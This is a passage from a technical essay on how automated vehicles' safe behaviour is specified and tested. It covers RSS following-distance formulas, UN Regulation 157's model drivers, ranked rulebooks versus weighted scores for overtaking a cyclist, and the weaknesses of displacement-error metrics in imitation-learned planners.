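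The proof works in heavy traffic because RSS treats each pair of vehicles separately. A planner calculates the acceleration limit each neighbour imposes and applies the strictest one. RSS therefore does not require a driver to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, since that duty could contradict the duty to brake for the vehicle ahead.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the argument for movement along the road with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof confirms that no collisions occur in the model, and it carries over to program code derived from the model. Whether a real vehicle is safe still depends on whether the road matches the model's assumptions.

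One premise of the proof is that the front vehicle never brakes harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that if it does, the proof fails and a crash may follow. A higher b_max makes such a crash less likely but lengthens the required gap. In the extreme case, the planner must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which at 25 m/s means leaving about 101 metres.

The formula also works only if b_min is smaller than b_max. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the car would stop in a shorter distance than the lorry. But the car is faster during the reaction time and just after it, and gains about 3.7 metres on the lorry, so at that gap it would hit the lorry before either had stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes a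 different distance equation for edge cases outside the original analysis.

The same paper gives more weight to road surfaces and slopes. Two vehicles can both obey RSS and still be unsafe because the road changes. Suppose the rear vehicle in the worked example reaches a patch of ice that limits its braking to 1 m/s², while the front vehicle is already back on dry tarmac. The minimum gap rises from 61.6 metres to about 325 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for wet or icy roads, but the vehicle needs information about the ice before reaching it. A vehicle that assumed ice everywhere would be safe, but *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* points out that few people would want to use it.

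The formula takes the two speeds and the gap as given, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' guarantee that the vehicle will not cause a crash covers planning but not perception. If the sensors measure the front vehicle's speed as 25 m/s when it is really 23, the calculated minimum distance is 6 metres too short. To limit such errors, they rely on independent sensors that can each detect an object and on testing the sensing system against about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

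Finally, the proof covers only the hazards in the model. The academic introduction to RSS states a "no comet" assumption that rules out a comet strike. Floodwater is a more likely omission, and a vehicle could keep the required distance from the one ahead while following it into a flooded underpass.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

Someone has to decide which worst cases are reasonable for drivers to assume. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models such as RSS. These assumptions are bounds on "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the term with a driver about to pass a pedestrian. The driver could allow for the pedestrian jumping sideways into the road at any moment, but most drivers rely on their experience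 of what pedestrians do.

RSS handles pedestrians similarly. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a reaction time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s². The pedestrian could then move at most 50 centimetres before stopping, so an approaching vehicle must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. If the pedestrian is waiting on the pavement at a red light, the vehicle may assume that they will stay there and pass at normal speed. If they step out when it is too late to brake, the vehicle can hit them and still have complied with RSS.

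IEEE 2846 specifies which kinds of behaviour to bound but leaves the values to developers. A later recommended practice from IEEE (2024) describes ways to find values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and check them against the model's output. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method by defining types of scenario, identifying which aspects of other road users' motion mattered for safety, and giving numerical bounds for each.

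No method of choosing these values covers every case. If developers set b_max to cover 99.9% of recorded braking, one braking manoeuvre in a thousand is harder than the proof assumes. If they use the hardest braking on record, the value depends on how much driving they recorded. The standard therefore depends on how people usually drive as well as on physics, which makes rare events hard to account for.

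### Regulation 157's model driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane once a driver switches them on. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of travel. The current version, the 01 series of amendments, took effect on 4 January 2023 and has been supplemented several times. It raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

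For cut-ins, the regulation sets a direct test. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The system must avoid a crash if

```
time to collision > v_rel/(2·6) + 0.35 s
```

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² can just match the other's speed before reaching it, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. The duty applies only if the other vehicle holds its lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

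Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in front of an automated vehicle travelling at 25 m/s. The Regulation 157 threshold is a time to collision of 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres. With b_min = 6 m/s² and the other values from the worked example, the RSS minimum is 46.4 metres. The figures differ so much because Regulation 157 gives the smallest gap at which the system must avoid a crash if the other driver does not brake, whereas RSS gives the gap that would keep the rear vehicle safe even if the other driver braked at 8 m/s².

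An annex extends the idea of a preventable crash to other situations: a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or brakes suddenly. Engineers simulate the scene with a model of a "competent and careful" human driver. If the model driver crashes, the scene counts as unpreventable. If the model driver avoids the crash, so must the automated system. The annex offers two such models as guidance. For cut-ins, their settings are:

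| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in when | the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | the other vehicle is moving sideways fast enough to conflict, and the gap is below a calculated safe value |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Brakes if | the time to collision is below 2 s | either of two risk measures is above zero |
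| Braking | 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g), reached in 0.6 s | in proportion to the risk, up to 4 m/s² normally and 6 m/s² in a critical situation |

If an automated vehicle is closing at 10 m/s on a car in the next lane when that car begins to cut in, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the first model driver brakes and by about 9.5 metres more while the driver slows to the other car's speed. A collision is therefore preventable if the cut-in starts 25 metres ahead, but not if it starts 15 metres ahead and the car is in the lane by the time the gap closes.

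The second model calculates its safe distances in much the same way as RSS, except that it leaves out acceleration during the reaction time. It assumes that the other vehicle can brake at up to 7 m/s², which makes it far more cautious than the first model. If the car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 55 metres ahead of the vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, the driver in the second model brakes gently, at about 2.5 m/s². The driver in the first waits until the gap is 10 metres and then brakes hard. A regulator could reasonably call either driver careful.

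### Recorded traffic and near-crashes

Many drivers keep less distance than such formulas require. In Maierhofer and colleagues' tests, more than a third of the highD drivers failed even a lenient version. A vehicle with more cautious settings would leave a gap that other drivers readily move into, and would then have to drop back again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their model to be useful as well as sound, and warn that an overly defensive vehicle confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

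Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested Regulation 157's two model drivers on 38 near-crashes in which a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver behind had braked in time. The near-crashes came from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in six regions of the United States. The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video and radar, removed the driver's braking and let each model take over, while the car that cut in kept to its original path. The only earlier test they knew of had used ordinary traffic from the highD dataset.

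The first model generally braked later than the human drivers, and it crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second braked substantially earlier than the humans, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The regulation's formula makes this plausible. In the 55-metre example, with two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres apart sideways, a drift of about 12 centimetres per second would pass the model's sideways check. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model falls short of the competent driver it is supposed to represent, that the second is too careful, and that both need substantial improvement.

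The sample is small and includes only drivers who avoided the crash by braking, so it cannot be used to estimate how often competent drivers fail. It also excludes cases in which distraction contributed or the driver steered away. The three crashes are still a serious problem for a benchmark, because an automated system's crash in those scenes would be excusable under the first model, even though ordinary volunteers stopped in time. Much less would be excusable under the second model. Because the annex offers both models as guidance, a system's result could depend on which one is used.

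### Can the assumptions be revised?

Defenders of such formulas reply that any standard rests on assumptions, and that in these formulas the assumptions are visible to everyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare RSS with the alternative of proving safety by mileage. They set a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Testing against that target would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Under RSS, the standard stays the same when the software changes, and people can debate b_max directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values because the values determine what all drivers may assume about one another.

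This is a good argument, and Olleja and colleagues' study supports it. They could test the two model drivers only because the regulation gives the formulas and settings, and open-source versions exist. But they point out that the regulation does not explain where the first model's values came from. A document from the Japanese car industry gives some of the background. The regulation sets the driver's reaction time at 0.75 seconds but gives no reason to prefer that figure to 0.6 or 0.9.

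The model drivers in UN Regulation 157 have been revised more slowly than they have been inspected. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises four supplements to the current series, the last adopted in June 2025. They cover topics such as data storage, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and none of the summaries mentions the model drivers.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the draft regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months of 30 July 2026. The competent and careful human driver remains the minimum standard. A British proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS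 guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies that standard, using a reference driver or another behaviour-based method. The proposal would make a poor model easier to replace, but it could also make the assumptions harder for outsiders to check if the numbers appear in each manufacturer's approval documents instead of a published annex.

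## Overtaking a cyclist across a solid line: ranked rules and weighted reasons

A car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road. The speed limit is 30 km/h, each of the two lanes is 3.5 metres wide, a double solid line forbids crossing into the other lane, and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can stay behind the cyclist or break the law and overtake. Safe-distance formulas don't determine which it should do, because it can keep a safe distance either way. A true-or-false formula for the solid line would rule out every overtake, however long the car had been following the cyclist.

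*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scene from a real case in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. The paper compares four trajectories: staying behind the cyclist, or overtaking with a small, medium or large gap beside the cyclist. A larger gap gives the cyclist more room but takes the car further over the line. To choose a trajectory, engineers can rank the rules by importance, or weight each consideration and add up the results.

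### Rules in order of priority

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described how they specified the behaviour of self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules are ranked by priority. An outcome includes the car's trajectory and the movements of everyone else in the scene. If the rules form a single list, a program compares two outcomes on the most important rule first. The outcome with the lower score is better, and if the scores tie, the program moves on to the next rule.

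Censi and colleagues treat no outcome as infeasible, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car still has to do something. They recommend scores that distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones, such as the time spent above a speed limit. For a collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body. A car that could not avoid the person would then brake as much as possible.

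In an invented example, the cyclist occupies the outer metre of the lane, the car is two metres wide and the clearance rule requires 1.5 metres. Progress is measured by the distance the car loses in ten seconds compared with driving at the speed limit.

| Violation score in metres | Small gap (0.75 m) | Medium gap (1.25 m) | Large gap (1.75 m) | Staying behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
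| Clearance: shortfall | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Solid line: distance over it | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Progress: distance lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 |

If the rules are ranked collision, clearance, solid line, progress, the car stays behind the cyclist. All four trajectories tie on collision, clearance eliminates the small and medium gaps, and the solid-line rule eliminates the large gap. If the last two rules are swapped, progress eliminates staying behind, and the car overtakes with a large gap. If clearance then moves to the bottom, the car overtakes with a small gap, because that trajectory crosses the line least.

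No strict ranking of these rules selects the medium gap, because it is worse than the large gap on clearance, worse than the small gap on the solid line, and no better than either on any other rule. Yet many drivers might choose a moderate gap and a moderate incursion over either extreme.

Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the planner for nuTonomy's research car, which had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the order reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

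A rulebook can also leave some pairs of rules unranked. Suppose a regulator ranks collision first and clearance second but does not rank the solid line against progress. Overtaking with the large gap still ranks above overtaking with the small or medium one, but the rulebook no longer ranks it against staying behind, so the manufacturer can choose between the two. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a country could publish a short rulebook and leave the details to companies. They prove that a company can rank an unranked pair, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule below all the others without reversing any preference in the original rulebook.

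The order of the rules can also determine whether fault matters more than harm. In another of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake. If avoiding at-fault collisions ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle there, at a higher speed but without being at fault.

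### When the outcome is uncertain

The table assumes that the road ahead is clear, but a car can only estimate this, and solid lines often mark places where drivers cannot see far. Suppose overtaking adds a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting an oncoming car that appears too late to avoid. The trajectories no longer tie on collision, so a strict ranking selects staying behind, whatever the order of the other rules. By the same reasoning, the car could never use the oncoming lane, even to pass a broken-down vehicle.

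Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, addresses this by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. For a rule r and a trajectory τ, the new violation score is:

```
r_risk(τ) = max( 0, ρ(r, τ) − γ )
```

The risk measure ρ turns the range of possible violation scores into one number, such as their average or the worst case. The threshold γ is the highest acceptable risk. Trajectories whose risk is below γ tie on that rule, so the next rule decides between them. If the collision threshold is slightly above the risk from an oncoming car, the order of the lower rules matters again.

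Thresholds can also make the medium gap rank first. If the clearance rule tolerates a shortfall of 0.25 metres and progress ranks above the solid line, the medium and large gaps tie on clearance and progress. The medium gap then ranks first because it takes the car less far over the line.

Choosing the risk measure can be difficult. In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows down, some of them may think it is letting them cross.

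| Option | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Squared impact speed if one does | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Hold speed, move 1 m out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | Lane keeping |

If a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision is acceptable, holding speed is best, because it breaks no other rule. If not, the car should brake hard or move over, depending on whether the lane rule tolerates a one-metre deviation. Braking gently has the highest average collision score, 1.75 compared with 0.225 for holding speed, because it draws more people into the road. But it can rank first if risk is measured by the worst case and the threshold lies between 175 and 225. A regulator who fixed the order of the rules but not the risk measures would therefore leave much of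 the car's behaviour undecided.

### Finding the smallest violation

A rulebook compares trajectories that a planner has already proposed. The planner in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the least bad trajectory when none satisfies every rule. Its rules are in signal temporal logic, which is related to the logic used for the German motorway rules and has a built-in robustness measure. In the main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and avoiding collisions ranks first, followed by progress and then lane keeping. This is close to the cyclist scene when progress ranks above the solid-line rule.

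They found that strict ranking reacts too strongly to tiny differences. If lower scores are better, a trajectory that scores 3.005 on one rule and 100 on the next beats one that scores 3.006 and 2. In their example, strict ranking puts the trajectory that makes the most progress but never returns to its lane ahead of one that gets almost as far and does return. A car that chose its trajectory this way might pass the cyclist and stay on the wrong side of the road.

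Their remedy is to sort the scores into numbered intervals, so that nearly equal amounts of progress tie and lane keeping decides. The planner then combines the interval numbers into a single cost:

```
cost = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + 1 × lane keeping
```

| Trajectory in the example | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
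| Stays in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This weighted sum works as a ranking because lane keeping can add at most 3 to the cost, so it can never outweigh one step of progress. Halder and colleagues also factor in how long a violation lasts, so that a brief overtake scores better than one that never ends.

In tests on 1,750 simulated scenarios with 12 ranked rules, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Even 0.38 seconds on a workstation is slow for a vehicle that has to replan several times a second.

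The 12-rule list would keep the car behind the cyclist, whereas the order in the main example would have it overtake. The list ranks lane keeping sixth and reaching a scheduled position last, and its rule about traffic flow does not apply behind a slow vehicle in the same lane. Halder and colleagues recommend that a human operator or an automated verification system approve any manoeuvre that breaks a rule on purpose. If neither approves, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

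In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) object that a fixed order of rules prevents trade-offs that depend on the situation. They also warn that a planner may find no solution and freeze if it treats every rule as strict. For example, a car on a partly blocked road may be unable to make way for an ambulance without crossing a double yellow line or driving too close to an obstacle. Their planner divides the rules into non-negotiable and negotiable ones, then relaxes the negotiable ones by the smallest total amount that makes a solution possible.

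Suppose the car has to pass the cyclist, and both clearance and the solid line are negotiable. With the numbers in the first table, the small and medium gaps, and every gap between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, require the same total relaxation of one metre, because each extra centimetre of clearance takes the car a centimetre further over the line. Wu and Lyu expect such ties. In a second stage, their planner compares the tied options, along with some that break the rules slightly more, by the risk to each road user, calculated as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity and the person's vulnerability. The planner discards an option if another is safer for someone and riskier for nobody, then picks the remaining option closest to a default controller's plan.

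The second stage matters because the smallest violation is not always the safest. In one simulation, an out-of-control vehicle approaches a car waiting at a red light. The smallest relaxation of the rules moves the car slightly into an emergency lane, where it is not allowed to drive. The second stage moves it further into the lane, out of the other vehicle's way.

But this method still ranks and weights the rules. It adds up the relaxations, which gives a metre of missing clearance the same weight as a metre over the line, and it divides the rules into two groups, which ranks them on two levels. In both of Wu and Lyu's experiments, staying on the drivable surface is the only non-negotiable rule, while keeping a safe distance from a pedestrian or cyclist is negotiable, although many people would expect the opposite.

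### Scoring the reasons of the people affected

Suryana and colleagues start from the people affected by a trajectory. Their framework draws on the idea of "meaningful human control". *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this idea arose from concern that nobody would be responsible for killings by autonomous weapons. Meaningful human control requires "tracking", which means that a system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the relevant people, and "tracing", which means that responsibility for that behaviour can be assigned to someone who is properly informed. The framework is meant to test tracking.

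It gives a trajectory T the score:

```
S(T) = B(w) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Σ_b α_ib · F_ib(T)
```

Each person or group affected is an "agent" i with one or more reasons b. At every moment, a function gives each reason a score between 0 and 1, and F is the average of that score over the trajectory. The weights α set how much each of an agent's reasons counts relative to the others, and the weights w do the same for the agents. The balance function B lowers the overall score S when the agents' weights are unequal. S is better when higher, unlike a violation score.

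In the cyclist scene, each of three agents has a single reason, so α drops out:

- The policymaker wants the car to obey the law. This score is 1 on the car's own side of the road and e^(−0.2d) when the car is d metres over the line.
- The driver wants to save time. This score is 1 until the car has followed the cyclist for longer than a set time, and e^(−0.2t) after t more seconds.
- The cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. This score falls at the same rate with each metre that the car is too close and with each second that it follows closely for too long.

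With equal weights, the small-gap overtake gets the highest score and staying behind the lowest. One reason is that the penalty for crossing the line is mild. When the car is three metres over the line, almost fully in the oncoming lane, the policymaker's score is still e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Averaging over time makes the penalty even milder, so if the car spends four seconds of a ten-second plan three metres over the line, the policymaker's average score is 0.82.

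Suppose the car stays behind the cyclist and the driver's patience runs out just as the plan begins. The driver's score then averages 0.43 over the ten seconds, and the cyclist's score also falls if the car follows closely. Staying behind raises the policymaker's score by 0.18 but lowers the driver's by 0.57. Even if the policymaker's score dropped to zero whenever the car was over the line, a four-second overtake would lower the policymaker's average by only 0.4.

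The functions also help to explain why the small gap beats the large one. Moving another metre sideways lowers the policymaker's score by 18% for as long as the car is over the line, but raises the cyclist's score by a similar proportion only while the car is alongside. When the car is behind or ahead of the cyclist, the extra metre changes the distance between them much less.

All of these calculations depend on the constant 0.2, which Suryana and colleagues use in every function. This makes a metre over the line as bad as a second of waiting. Suryana and colleagues cite studies showing that drivers become impatient and that cyclists change their behaviour when a vehicle follows them for a long time. These studies support the direction of the curves but not the choice of 0.2.

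None of the functions separately penalizes a collision. If the cyclist's comfortable distance were two metres, the distance part of the cyclist's score would still be 0.67 when the car touched the bicycle. The planner therefore has to exclude collisions before the framework compares the remaining trajectories. A rulebook does this directly with a collision rule at the top.

### The balance function

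Suryana and colleagues added the balance function because ignoring a relevant person's reasons would undermine meaningful human control. For n agents with weights wᵢ and ideal weights wᵢ*, normally 1/n each, the formula is:

```
B(w) = ( 1 − √( (1/n)·Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² ) / √( Σ(wᵢ*)² ) ) · min( wᵢ / wᵢ* )
```

The first factor falls as the weights move away from the ideal, and the second is zero if any agent has zero weight. Equal weights give B = 1.

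With weights of 0.2 for the policymaker, 0.6 for the driver and 0.2 for the cyclist, the square root of the average squared difference from one third is 0.189. Dividing by √(1/3), or 0.577, gives 0.327, so the first factor is 1 − 0.327 = 0.673. The smallest ratio is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6. The balance value is 0.673 × 0.6 = 0.404. The paper reports 0.487, which is the result without the division by 0.577.

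This error does not affect which trajectory is chosen. B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every candidate's score by the same number. It affects the choice only when a weight is zero, because every candidate then scores zero. Adjusting the balance function B while it stays above zero therefore cannot change the order of the candidates under this formula, although Suryana and colleagues suggest that engineers may sometimes have to adjust it as well as the weights to obtain a different decision.

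The balance function can still affect when the car reconsiders its plan. In the simulation, the system looks for alternatives once the score falls below 0.7. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, no trajectory could score above 0.404, so a car with the same threshold would constantly look for alternatives.

### How ranking and weighting differ

When Suryana and colleagues varied the weights, the decision was to overtake with a small gap if the driver had most of the weight, to overtake with a large gap if the cyclist did, and to stay behind if the policymaker did. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, a slight change in the weights changed the decision. A ranking has no weights, but swapping two neighbouring rules can change the decision just as abruptly.

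With weights, enough of one benefit can make up for any loss elsewhere, so the case for crossing the line grows stronger the longer the car waits behind the cyclist. If the solid line ranks above progress, waiting makes no difference, and the car would stay behind the cyclist even if covering five kilometres took an hour instead of ten minutes. But a ranking that puts the cyclist's clearance first also prevents a driver's impatience from ever outweighing that clearance, which a weighted score can allow.

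Weighting also allows compromises. With the violation scores in the first table, a weighted sum selects the medium gap if a metre over the line has more than half the weight of a metre of missing clearance, but less than its full weight, and delay has enough weight to rule out staying behind. Engineers would have to justify those weights, and Halder and colleagues warn that suitable weights vary from scene to scene, that people misinterpret them, and that quantities in different units often need rescaling before summing. Their own intervals also need some tuning, though engineers can set them for one rule at a time.

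The two methods can work together. Wongpiromsarn points out that a single ranked list and a weighted sum are both special cases of a rulebook, because engineers can weight rules of equal rank against one another. For the cyclist scene, a sensible rulebook might put collision and a minimum clearance at the top and weigh the solid line against delay further down. Engineers could also split progress into two rules, ranking a rule against delaying traffic for more than two minutes above the solid line and ordinary progress below it. The car would then wait for a while before overtaking, and anyone could look up the limit in the rulebook.

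### Who sets the order or the weights?

Censi and colleagues argue that national regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and that engineers should not choose the most important ones. Getting the order wrong can endanger people, as when Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026. Suryana and colleagues list the lack of a method for setting weights as a limitation of the scoring framework. They start with equal weights, which are not neutral because they give one driver's wish to save a few minutes as much influence as a law made for everyone on the road.

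Surveys could inform these choices, but there is little direct evidence about cyclists and solid lines. The largest relevant study, *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), showed people pairs of videos of a simulated car driving through the same scene in two ways and asked which was more reasonable. Sixty-five people gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs. Experts at the self-driving company Motional had written a 14-rule rulebook without seeing the answers. The rulebook agreed with the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. The median participant agreed with that preference 84.1% of the time.

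This is a good result for a handwritten ranking, and it suggests that ordinary people's judgements do not differ greatly from the experts' priorities. More than 90% of people made the same choice on 763 of the pairs, but on another 180 they split 60 to 40 or closer, so no ranking can match everyone's preferences on those pairs.

Helou and colleagues excluded bicycles and acknowledge that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation. None of their 14 rules concerns progress. Staying behind the cyclist at a proper distance would break none of the rules, so their rulebook would never favour overtaking.

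Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about almost the same scene. The car was on a road with double yellow lines, the cyclist was riding at half its speed, the opposite lane was empty and the passenger had an important meeting. Only one expert, a specialist in law, said the car should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, since following would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger or make the cyclist uneasy. Most treated safety as essential and the traffic rule as flexible, which corresponds to ranking progress above the rule against crossing the solid line.

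The interviewers asked experts what the people in the scene would do next, and only some experts went on to say what the car should do, so the interviews are not a poll on whether it should overtake. Many who expected the car to overtake thought the human driver would take over, which is not possible in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Concern about safety also led experts to opposite conclusions. One thought the car would follow the cyclist to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought it should overtake because a slow car disrupts traffic and creates other risks. Anyone designing a single "safety" function would have to choose between these views before setting its weight.

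According to one British expert, UK law allows drivers to cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. The cyclist here is riding at about 3 mph, so the overtake would be legal in Britain under that exception. Legislators can remove this conflict by writing such an exception, and a car that followed the law strictly could then pass the cyclist without anyone having to decide how much weight to give the solid line.

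### Considerations that nobody listed

Neither method accounts for anything that its rules or functions don't measure. Suppose a person is walking along the far edge of the road, and the large-gap overtake would bring the car close to them. The only agents in Suryana and colleagues' scene are the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, so the pedestrian's presence doesn't change the scores of the four trajectories. In a rulebook, two outcomes are equivalent if they have the same score on every rule, even if they differ in other ways. A general rule about clearance to pedestrians would cover this person, but only if whoever wrote the rules had thought to include one.

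A short list can miss many considerations. In the interviews, the experts' reasons fell into 13 categories, including emissions, local customs and public acceptance, while the score includes only three reasons. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production software, which covered a limited area of operation. They estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including rules for rare cases such as not scaring farm animals.

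It is also hard to add a missing consideration without changing earlier decisions. A new rule at the bottom of a rulebook leaves earlier preferences intact, but it only breaks ties. In the cyclist scene, a bottom rule about the pedestrian on the far side would have no effect, because the rules above it have already chosen a trajectory. To protect the pedestrian, engineers would have to put the rule near the top, where it could change decisions in scenes they had already tested. In the weighted score, adding the pedestrian as a fourth agent would reduce each equal weight from a third to a quarter, which could also change earlier decisions.

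Data on people's preferences can help find such omissions. When Helou and colleagues compared their rulebook with the crowd's answers, the disagreements suggested changes to existing rules and some new ones. Censi and colleagues also propose that people write the highest-ranked safety rules, while the less critical rules, and settings such as the minimum clearance, are learned from observed driving. But both methods only help with situations that appear in the data, and the situations Helou and colleagues showed the crowd did not include a bicycle.

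## Recorded human driving as the standard

Human drivers react to many things that engineers would not think to list, and a planner can learn those reactions by imitating recorded drives. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes imitation as the standard way to build end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a trajectory. During training, the planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene, and the software adjusts the planner to reduce the distance between that proposal and the reference trajectory, the path the human drove. Testers have often used the same distance to score the planner on other recordings.

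### Displacement error

Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, give the two usual measures. If p is the planned position and h the human's position at each of T moments, they are:

```
average displacement error = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖
final displacement error   = ‖p_T − h_T‖
```

Suppose a human drives straight ahead at 12 m/s. One plan follows the same line more carefully, at 10 m/s. Another keeps the human's speed but runs 1.5 metres further to the right, into the kerb.

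| Distance from the human | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower plan | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m | 4 m | 6 m |
| Plan into the kerb | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

The plan that hits the kerb gets the better score on both measures. The formulas count a metre sideways the same as a metre forwards, although a metre sideways is much more likely to matter, and they don't account for where the road ends.

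Scoring a plan by its distance from the recorded path also treats that path as the only right one. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle two metres to the left and half pass two metres to the right. A plan that goes straight into the obstacle is always two metres off, while a plan that passes on the left is either zero or four metres off, which is the same on average. Training commonly minimises the squared distance, which averages 4 for the plan that hits the obstacle and 8 for the plan that avoids it, so it favours the collision.

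Some tests let a model propose several trajectories and score only the one closest to the recorded human trajectory. On *SinD 2.0*, the drone recordings of Chinese intersections, the prediction model QCNet had a final error of 6.57 metres for its first choice and 1.52 metres for the closest of its candidates. A vehicle can't select its trajectory this way, because it has to choose one before anyone knows what the human would have done.

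Averaging over a whole dataset hides further problems. For a 2021 prediction challenge, Waymo selected about 7% of the trajectories in one of its datasets as interesting. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found that on the selected vehicles, a neural network from the challenge had an average error of 1.48 metres, compared with 3.89 metres for a formula that assumes everyone keeps their current speed and direction. On the other vehicles, the formula's error was 0.64 metres and the network's was 0.81. The network's developers had trained it only on the selected trajectories, which probably explains much of the reversal. The formula's small error on the other vehicles also shows how predictable most traffic is.

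### Speed and past motion on nuScenes

In 2023, two studies showed how well a planner could perform by relying on that predictability. Both used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore, that researchers commonly used to compare end-to-end planners.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small neural network that used no cameras or laser scanners. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's positions and headings at four recent moments, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error over three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner.

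The software set the command to "left" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres left in the next three seconds, so the command revealed part of the answer. The comparison with VAD was fair because VAD also received such a command, but the test was easier than driving.

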